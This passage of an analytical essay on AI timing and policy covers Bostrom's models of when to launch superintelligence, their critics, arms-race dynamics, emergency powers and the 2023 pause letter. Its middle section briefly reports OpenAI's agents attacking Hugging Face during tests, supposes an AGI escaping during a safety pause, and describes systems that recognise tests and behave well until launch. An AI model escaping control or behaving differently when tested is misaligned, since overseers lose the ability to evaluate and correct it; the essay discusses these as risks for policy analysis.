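The model compares average life expectancies, so a launch that gave people 140 more years on average could still have a 90 percent chance of killing everyone immediately. Bostrom has told critics that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97 percent risk acceptable would be misleading. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy to just 60 years, launching would increase the average only at risks below 33 percent.

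### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more research on safety. In Bostrom's next model, people have a yearly chance of death *m*₀ of 2.5 percent before the launch, which corresponds to 40 remaining years, and *m*₁ of 0.07 percent after a successful one. Safety research reduces the risk of a fatal launch at a constant rate *r*. Waiting raises life expectancy until that risk falls to

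(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk falls to about 19 percent. Reaching that level from 50 percent takes 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait, but average remaining life would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would be 3.9 years. If it cut the risk by only 1 percent a year, people should launch at once, because too many would die before the launch became much safer.

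Bostrom then adds three complications:

- **Discounting.** At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33 present years, while 40 years is worth about 18. The prize is then much smaller compared with what people already have.
- **Quality of life.** He supposes that each year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now. This makes the prize larger again.
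- **Diminishing value.** Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics on which twice as many years are worth only about 1.67 times as much.

Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the row above. The second column follows from his formulas, assuming no safety progress, and the others give the delays he reports.

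| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Later life twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
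| Diminishing value of years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The 97 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, and an ordinary rate cuts it by more than half. The delays change less, but they still leave a lot of danger. With all the complications included, a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21 percent.

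The model makes waiting look deadlier than it is by assuming that 2.5 percent of people die each year from the start. The real figure is about 0.8 percent, because most living people are young and will die decades from now. Putting 0.8 percent into the formula would lengthen the delay of 9.4 years to about 19. That overcorrects, since the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, but far fewer people would die during a delay of a year or two than the model implies.

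Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch, though he does not put a number on the effect. A very old or sick person may not survive a nine-year wait, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose if the launch fails. People in poor countries are on average younger than people in rich countries, but still have fewer years left to live.

The main exception Bostrom considers is the "full cup" view, on which people gain little from living much beyond seventy. If that were true, the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best delay would be much longer. He rejects the view because he thinks extra years in old age seem to matter less mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up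 at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that developers could launch AGI today and that safety research always advances at the same pace. A more realistic model separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems.

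In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 percent a year for one year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. The risk therefore falls by about 23 percent over the five years before AGI, and the remaining risk falls by about 30 percent in the first 0.3 years (less than four months) after it.

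In this scenario, the best pause is 9.4 months if a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, 1.3 years if the risk would be 50 percent, and 2.2 years if it would be 80 percent. In the 50 percent case, the risk would fall to about 39 percent by the time AGI arrived and to 20 percent by launch.

At the same rates, a pause near the end would reduce risk more than one now. A year's delay at the current rate of progress would lower a 50 percent risk to 47.5 percent, while a year's pause with a finished AGI would lower it to about 28 percent.

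Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they can build AGI, then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, the best plan in the middle case would be to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years. Compared with waiting for AGI and then pausing, they would launch five years earlier, but with a risk of about 26 percent instead of 20. If the starting risk were 80 percent, hurrying would no longer help.

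The advice to hurry assumes that the burst of safety progress would be just as large if AGI came five years sooner. It might be smaller, because developers would have fewer trained safety researchers and less time to protect their systems against theft. In the model, all the danger also comes at launch. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, but thinks his reasoning still applies to a gradual one. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face during tests, which is a reason to doubt that. An AGI might escape during the pause, while researchers were studying it to make it safe.

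Bostrom also considers developers who do not know how dangerous their system is and learn from tests. In his model, a system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 80 percent of the time. Developers who launch after good results and wait after bad ones do better than those who fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. The model leaves out systems that recognise tests and behave well until launch. Such systems would lead developers to launch when they should wait.

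### Pauses that do harm

A badly planned pause could be worse than none, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause or a campaign for one might backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI may advance explosively once the pause ends, and society will have had no practice living with weaker systems. A temporary pause may also become permanent, because whoever is in charge on each new launch date may prefer to wait a little longer.

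Other problems come from how governments run a pause. Rules may add paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the armed forces, where fewer outsiders can see it. A ban that some countries ignore would leave development to the countries least willing to cooperate. Strict enforcement could require controls that make the world more totalitarian.

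Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra precautions. This kind of pause requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but would bring more of the other dangers. An international ban could prevent the work from moving abroad, but would be especially likely to become permanent. He also sees room for a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

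Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these harms are, so his list is not enough to determine whether a particular pause would be worthwhile. He grants that even an unsuccessful call for a pause might increase funding for safety research.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's figures depend on the premise that an aligned superintelligence would greatly extend life. If there is only a 10 percent chance that a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, and they otherwise still have 40, the average is 176 years. The highest risk at which launching is better than never launching then falls from 97 to 77 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, it falls from 44 to about 7 percent, assuming no improvement in quality of life. The average would be the same if the treatment certainly worked but reached only a tenth of the population. Accepting a high risk can therefore be justified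 even when life extension is unlikely to work or to reach most people, but mainly for those who value years in the distant future almost as much as the next few.

People might also find other ways to live longer, which Bostrom agrees would justify a longer wait. If medicine reduced age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, people could wait 50 years for AGI and be about as likely to die first as they now are during a wait of less than ten years. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and most of his tables assume it will not happen.

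Death is the worst outcome in these models, so they leave out the possibility that AI systems, or people who control them, would keep others alive in misery. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. The models also assign no value to human control for its own sake, so a handover that left everyone healthy for 1,400 years would count as a complete success.

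In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people care about other things besides their own well-being. He expects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing whether people would accept this trade.

Bostrom thinks people's wishes on behalf of others roughly cancel out. An old woman might want to delay the launch for her grandchild's sake, while the grandchild might want to hurry it for the old woman's sake. Häggström answers that this argument covers only people alive today, while he also cares about generations not yet born. When other critics raised the same point, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never do.

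The comparison with surgery also has a problem with consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said that people can study the consequences of a choice regardless of who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but a surgeon who calculates that an operation would raise a patient's life expectancy still needs the patient's consent.

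Averages also don't show who dies. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. By this measure, killing 97 percent of people to give the rest 1,400 years of life is as good as taking a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option monstrous, yet it would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

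Bostrom does not present the person-affecting stance as his considered view. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the best timeline, all things considered, depends on important factors that the analysis omits. He told critics that he would not argue that the stance was correct, but that it might have a place in a more complex view, like one group in a "moral parliament". He also says in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

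Häggström thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion, and he criticizes Bostrom for publishing this analysis while postponing the one that includes future generations. Philosophers often work out what follows from views they do not hold, and Bostrom states his assumptions openly. Still, policymakers may remember the slogan about harbors more easily than the assumptions behind it.

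### Counting future generations

Bostrom had taken the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He later summarised the paper as showing that even a very long delay in technological development can be best if it lowers existential risk. Delay only postpones the future that extinction would prevent. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years. A thousand-year delay would use up a millionth of that time, so it would be worth accepting if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. David Thorstad's work shows that this reasoning depends on later dangers being very small.

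On this view, safety matters more than speed, but speed still matters if superintelligence would protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered plagues. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* gives the rough rule that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. He also worried that selfish actors who wanted to survive should be willing to accept even more risk.

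A small calculation shows where the two views part. Let *h* be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation, and suppose a successful launch would remove that danger. To give humanity the best chance of survival, people should wait until the risk of a fatal launch falls to

*h* / (*h* + *r*)

This rule is almost the same as the person-affecting one, but it uses humanity's chance of dying instead of an individual's. If *h* is 0.1 percent a year and safety research cuts the AI risk by 10 percent a year, people should wait until that risk is about 0.9 percent. Starting from 50 percent, this takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 under the person-affecting rule. In Bostrom's model, about 60 percent of the people now alive would die before then. If *h* were 1 percent a year, the wait would be about 17 years.

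Many people care about both existing and future people, and even a little concern for future people can justify a much longer delay. In the example with a delay of 9.4 years, people willing to give up a tenth of their expected remaining life could wait about 20 years instead. Their average remaining life would fall from 910 to about 820 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 percent.

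The two views agree about when a year of delay is most valuable, because that depends on how quickly research makes AI safer, not on whose lives count. If progress is fastest just after developers build AGI, both favour pausing then, before deployment. They disagree about when to end the delay. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, a pause of 1.3 years lowers the risk to 20 percent, and another year would lower it by only one percentage point. In Bostrom's model, that is too little to justify the deaths during the extra year. On the impersonal view, people should keep waiting if the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe is below about 1 percent.

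Even the shorter pause may be hard to achieve. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead. Its rivals would have to agree to stop too, and to let others check that they had stopped. They would need to negotiate this agreement before anyone had built AGI, so that it was ready when it was most useful.

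## How urgency can distort policy

Critics say that a sense of urgency about AI leads to arms races, emergency powers, hasty rules, neglect of present harms, and coercion based on guesses. They could be right even if every premise of the argument for urgency is true, because people who believe a danger is close do not always respond in ways that reduce it. For example, rivals have to trust each other to agree on a pause, and people who think time is short may be less willing to take that risk.

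### Racing to get there first

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence may come soon and could end in disaster, and he concludes that "the United States must win". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage to whoever leads. He wants democratic countries to keep a healthy lead to give themselves a margin of error in the dangerous period around the arrival of superintelligence. He also thinks only American leadership could realistically produce a regime to stop the technology from spreading.

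A short window encourages racing because it leaves less time for cooperation to pay off. Suppose the earlier racing game repeats every year, so that two developers each gain 3 points a year while both hold back. A developer that starts racing gains 4 that year, but its rival then races too, and from then on both gain 2. If *δ* is the chance each year that the contest continues for another year, a developer's expected gains are

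holding back: 3/(1 − *δ*)  racing: 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Holding back is better only if *δ*, the chance that the contest continues for another year, is above one half. Developers who expect the contest to last ten years (*δ* = 0.9) would gain 30 by holding back and 22 by racing. If they see a 70 percent chance that someone will win within the year (*δ* = 0.3), they would gain about 4.3 by holding back and 4.9 by racing.

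But warnings about AI usually include a danger as well as a date. Suppose the contest lasts only one year, and any race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a loss of control that leaves both developers with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 2.8 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 that each gets if both hold back. A developer that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing too, so the two need to trust each other to hold back. Someone who believes only the date has a reason to hurry, but also believing in the danger gives them a reason to seek an agreement.

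Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about states in *The Manhattan Trap*. The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. They argue that, if those assumptions hold, a race also makes war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely.

American policy has adopted much of the language of a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a commission advising Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and that the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used the idea of a race. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and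 that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

These examples show that talk of a race influences policy, but not that belief in a short window causes it. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", yet the administration he serves wants to win the race, partly by getting the world to use American technology. Belief in a short window probably mattered more under President Biden. According to Transformer, his officials restricted chip exports to China partly because they feared that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance.

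It is also doubtful that China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and its government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. Both points come from Transformer, whose author has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they aren't independent support for his conclusion. Several heads of Chinese AI companies do say they are pursuing AGI, and a government could hide its intentions.

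*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim that the real race is mainly between American companies. If so, American law could slow much of it without a treaty. But China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was trying to dominate it. One Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the American Action Plan had made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes similar warnings, in essays from a Cambridge University project, that talk of an arms race can be self-fulfilling.

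Aschenbrenner would reply that a country with a lead can spend part of it on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would work, because China might attack before it fell too far behind, a monopoly could help an American dictator, and the current administration has shown little concern for alignment. Racing could also use up the lead. A rival that needed a year to reach the leader's present level would need only six months if it doubled its speed in response.

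They also point out that governments are less likely to start a preventive war over superintelligence while they regard it as science fiction. A campaign that convinced them of the danger would remove this protection. The campaign would then have to offer them a way to check on each other, or the warning could increase the risk of war.

### Emergency powers

In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that a danger becomes a security issue through a process called securitisation. Someone with authority declares that the danger threatens the survival of something the audience values, and that only extraordinary measures will do. If the audience agrees, the government can take steps that people would otherwise reject.

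*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay, gives the example of a coal power station whose smoke kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Hardly anyone would expect the neighbour to bomb the station. But if a missile from the same country killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a real possibility, even though fewer people had died.

The theory describes how governments come to use extraordinary powers but doesn't show whether they need them, since a government would have to make the same kind of declaration about a real asteroid. Calls for urgent action on AI fit the pattern closely, because the people making them say that human survival is at stake and normal politics is too slow.

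Writers disagree about how easily such calls succeed. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) claims that abstract threats meet little resistance because people have no direct experience to contradict them. Rendall and colleagues expect the same lack of experience to make policymakers dismiss superintelligence. So far, the American record fits the second view better. In September 2026, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, and his administration has mostly used national security as a reason to build faster. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that Trump endorsed, as an example of spending that backers justify as necessary to stay competitive.

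The effect of urgency may depend on whose survival people think is at stake. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on work by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to persuade governments that something, such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons or the ozone hole, threatened all of humanity. The attempts tended to fail when great powers treated the issue as one of national security, because they then competed instead of restraining themselves. *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. On this account, a warning that names AI as the enemy should do less harm than one that names China.

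Appeals to humanity may be partly a result of easy cooperation, not only a cause of it. Governments can make such appeals more easily when cooperation demands little of them, as it did in the case of the ozone layer. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, the European Union and China describe AI threats in similar terms but govern AI differently. Institutions and interests evidently have a large effect on what governments do after they declare a danger.

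Many people fear that emergency powers would outlast the emergency. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Congress gave sixteen of the act's surveillance provisions an end date, but made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Another of the sixteen, which intelligence agencies used to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, lapsed only in 2020. End dates therefore offer some protection, but it is weak if legislators renew powers by habit.

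Control could also pass to a few companies. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that the AI executives who warned of extinction had proposed regulations that would further cement their own power. A $50 million annual licence, for example, would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would take half the revenue of a company with $100 million. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, 23.5 percent put the centralisation of power among their three most concerning AI risks, and only weapons and cyberattacks concerned more of them.

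Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California's 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, which is hard to explain if large developers expect safety rules to protect them from competition. Doing nothing would also leave power concentrated, since a few executives already make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. A good test of an emergency measure is whether it gives someone new power over AI or only takes power away. A government that can inspect data centres and shut them down has less power to abuse than one that can decide what they build.

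### Rules made in a hurry

The political scientist Moshe Maor defines policy overreaction as policy that imposes costs on society, real or perceived, without benefits that make up for them. A government that feels it has little time is more likely to overreact, because it considers fewer options and cannot try them out first.

In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. American officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918, and they had only a few months to make a vaccine before the next flu season. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one in every 100,000 people who received it. Officials stopped the programme in December.

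Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme for the US government, criticised officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. Only the decision to make it was urgent. The government could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the disease spread. Similarly, a government worried about AI could train inspectors and draft an emergency law now without yet deciding when to stop a training run.

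Maor's definition is hard to apply to precautions. If a danger does not occur, a precaution against it will seem to have had no benefit, even if it was sensible. People who insure a house that never burns down have not overreacted. A precaution should be judged by whether it was reasonable given what people knew when they took it.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the word "technopanic" to extreme public reactions to AI. Extreme language does not show that the resulting rules were bad, and the history of actual AI rules is less clear. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and the change took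 effect six days before the original date. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties would now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

This was an embarrassing failure of planning, but it does not show that fear of superintelligence produces bad law. Legislators had spent three years on the Act, and the postponed duties mainly concern harms such as discrimination. Legislators also corrected the timetable before companies had to comply, so the mistake was not permanent.

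EU lawmakers added the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models late in the legislative process. A model falls under these rules by default if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a threshold that progress in AI could quickly make obsolete. But the Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. This flexibility is probably the best protection against an early mistake, because it lets a legislature act quickly on the principle and leave the details easy to revise.

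### Crowding out present harms

A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Lazar and colleagues made the argument more fully that year. They thought that runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could predict. They considered other AI risks as important and more urgent, and thought people could reduce them immediately. They also argued that a malicious or careless person using AI could do the same kind of damage long before an AI turned on humans by itself.

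Their argument depends on the timeline. They wrote that if industry leaders really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. Some forecasters now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, so runaway AI no longer looks safely distant. This strengthens the challenge to the companies, because their executives call the danger urgent and have so far stopped work for only weeks at a time.

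*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of existential risk is convenient for executives, whether or not they believe it, because it lets them avoid discussing the known harms of their products. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in schools was growing. But if that opposition was growing while warnings of extinction filled the news, the warnings can't have distracted people very much.

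*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge of distraction into steps. For example, talk of extinction would have to cause hype and investment, and these would have to draw attention away from present harms. The talk may not have caused the investment, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how such narratives affect public opinion in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All participants were in the United States except 1,500 in Britain in the second experiment. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read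 nothing. The headlines were real ones, rewritten with ChatGPT in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same.

Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third experiment included all three ratings. Reading headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how it changed ratings of immediate harms. The *P* value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the large number of hypotheses.

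| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and its *P* value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The unadjusted *P* value there implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 in that sample is unlikely. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

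Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and they do not measure what legislators do. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a committee with twenty days for hearings has only fifteen left for other issues if it spends five on superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results leave open how institutions divide their agendas, money and expertise.

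Some evidence suggests that institutions did shift their attention. A 2023 Carnegie Endowment commentary observed that Britain's AI summit that year centred on "safety", a word people often associate with superintelligence, rather than on topics such as democracy. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for drafting rules for hypothetical systems while workers rely on increasingly inadequate laws.

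The same essay criticises President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although it acknowledges that the order also covered civil rights, competition, labour and discrimination. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. This removed protections against both present and future harms, and the cause was opposition to regulation in general. To show that concern about extinction had crowded out other work, a critic would have to find hearings, staff or money that moved from that work to extinction risk.

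### Weak numbers and coercion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not rely on anyone's p(doom). In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they republished in 2026, they compare such numbers to a claim that aliens have an 80 percent chance of landing within ten years. Nobody would act on that claim without asking for the evidence. But people tend to trust a number more than a vague worry, because most published probabilities come from a tested method.

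Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no comparable record exists for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, but neither helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact largely from theory, because an asteroid's path depends on well-understood physics, but nobody has a similarly reliable theory of AI and society.

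Estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on the forecasters' judgement. A forecaster with a good record on elections may be better than most people at judging AI risk too, but there are no past AI-caused extinctions to check this against. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these estimates to justify public policy. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a forecasting project.

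Their reason is partly about legitimacy. They argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. Companies and users would lose something valuable, and a government that could not explain the probability behind the ban could not properly justify it to them.

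The usual reply to this objection is that inaction also rests on an estimate of probability. If people would learn nothing by waiting, the measure in the earlier example, which costs 2 and halves a loss of 100, is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 4 percent. A government that rejects the measure because of the objection is in effect betting that the chance is lower, and it has no better way to estimate that chance than the people it disagrees with. Rendall and colleagues add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

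Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that coercion needs a justification and leaving people alone does not. This argument works well for choices that affect only the chooser, but it is less convincing here because someone who builds a dangerous system exposes everyone else to it, and those people can reasonably object too. Many governments already put the burden of proof on the producer in such cases. For example, a company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it.

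A government can also look for measures it can justify without settling on one estimate of the danger. If informed estimates range from 0.5 to 50 percent, a measure that would halve a loss of 100 is worth between 0.25 and 25. It is worth taking on every estimate if it costs less than 0.25, and on none if it costs more than 25. Requiring developers to report serious incidents might well be in the first group. For measures in between, such as a long ban on training larger models, the choice depends on the estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully.

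### What a fixed date does

Climate campaigners have more experience than AI campaigners with public deadlines. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. Newspapers and activists turned this into a claim that the world had twelve years left to save itself.

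Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues objected to treating 2030 as a deadline in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). Climate damage grows with each tonne of emissions rather than jumping suddenly in 2030. They worried that a deadline could lead to cynicism or despair and help justify drastic measures such as solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

How much credibility forecasters lose when a predicted date passes depends on the odds they gave. Suppose listeners trust two forecasters equally. One, a sceptic, gives a 5 percent chance that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2027, and the other gives 40 percent. If it doesn't happen by then, listeners who apply Bayes' rule will lower their confidence in the second forecaster from 50 percent to about 39 percent. If that forecaster had been 95 percent sure, their confidence would fall to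 5 percent. Forecasters who give honest odds can therefore remain credible after a date passes, but campaigners and journalists often repeat the date without the odds.

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* presents alarm about AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as a magazine's 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine. The list leaves out warnings that came true, and it could never include a correct warning of human extinction because nobody would be left to record it. Still, people judge new warnings by old ones, so every false deadline makes the next warning less persuasive.

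A fixed date also changes which measures look sensible. Suppose a treaty would take five years and remove half the risk, while an emergency order would take one year and remove a tenth. If everyone believes they have exactly two years, the treaty looks worthless. But if there is a 30 percent chance that they have only two years and a 70 percent chance that they have more than five, the treaty removes 35 percent of the risk on average and the order only 10 percent.

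The comparison with climate is imperfect because AI might have a point of no return. A remedy that arrived a month after it could be useless, whereas cutting emissions in 2031 would still help. But nobody knows when that point would come, so a public deadline for AI is as artificial as the one for climate.

It is also unclear whether an early date makes people more willing to act. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk people read about, not how soon it would arrive. A direct test would give people the same warning with different dates, such as 2028 and 2045, and then ask whether they supported a pause. An early date might increase support, or it might make people think it was already too late.

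### What counts against acting soon

Most of these objections count only against particular measures. The danger of a race counts against responding to a warning by trying to win the race, but not against protecting models from theft. The record of emergency powers counts against granting them without firm limits. The swine flu programme is an argument for separating preparing a measure from using it, and the weakness of p(doom) estimates is an argument against burdensome coercion that only a high estimate could justify.

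Some of the objections apply to any public alarm, whatever policy it recommends, because people who give a warning cannot control how others respond. If most governments respond to a short timeline by racing, a public campaign could do harm even if it asked for a treaty. Alarm could also take attention away from present harms that are easier to fix, or use up trust that people will need later. These drawbacks are real but hard to measure, and they apply much less to work that needs no public alarm, such as alignment research.

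Waiting would not avoid the distortions either. If the danger is real and becomes obvious only late, governments will be more frightened and have less time, and they are most likely to seize broad powers and pass careless laws under those conditions. A legislature that starts five years before it needs a rule can hold hearings, try the rule on a small scale and repeal what does not work, but with only five weeks it can do little except hand the decision to whoever is in charge.

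## Deadlines that have been set, and what followed

Since 2023, people who think time to act is running out have told governments and AI companies to act by a certain date, or before it is too late. Some of what followed is binding, meaning that a court or regulator can enforce it. Voluntary commitments last only as long as those who made them choose to keep them. Statements don't bind anyone, and neither do bills that have yet to pass.

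### A six-month pause

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should force them to if they did not stop quickly. They said that laboratories were racing to build systems nobody could understand or reliably control. They wanted time to write shared safety rules and set up regulators, but did not forecast a point of no return.

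No major laboratory announced such a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it said the model was better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated an AI company, xAI.

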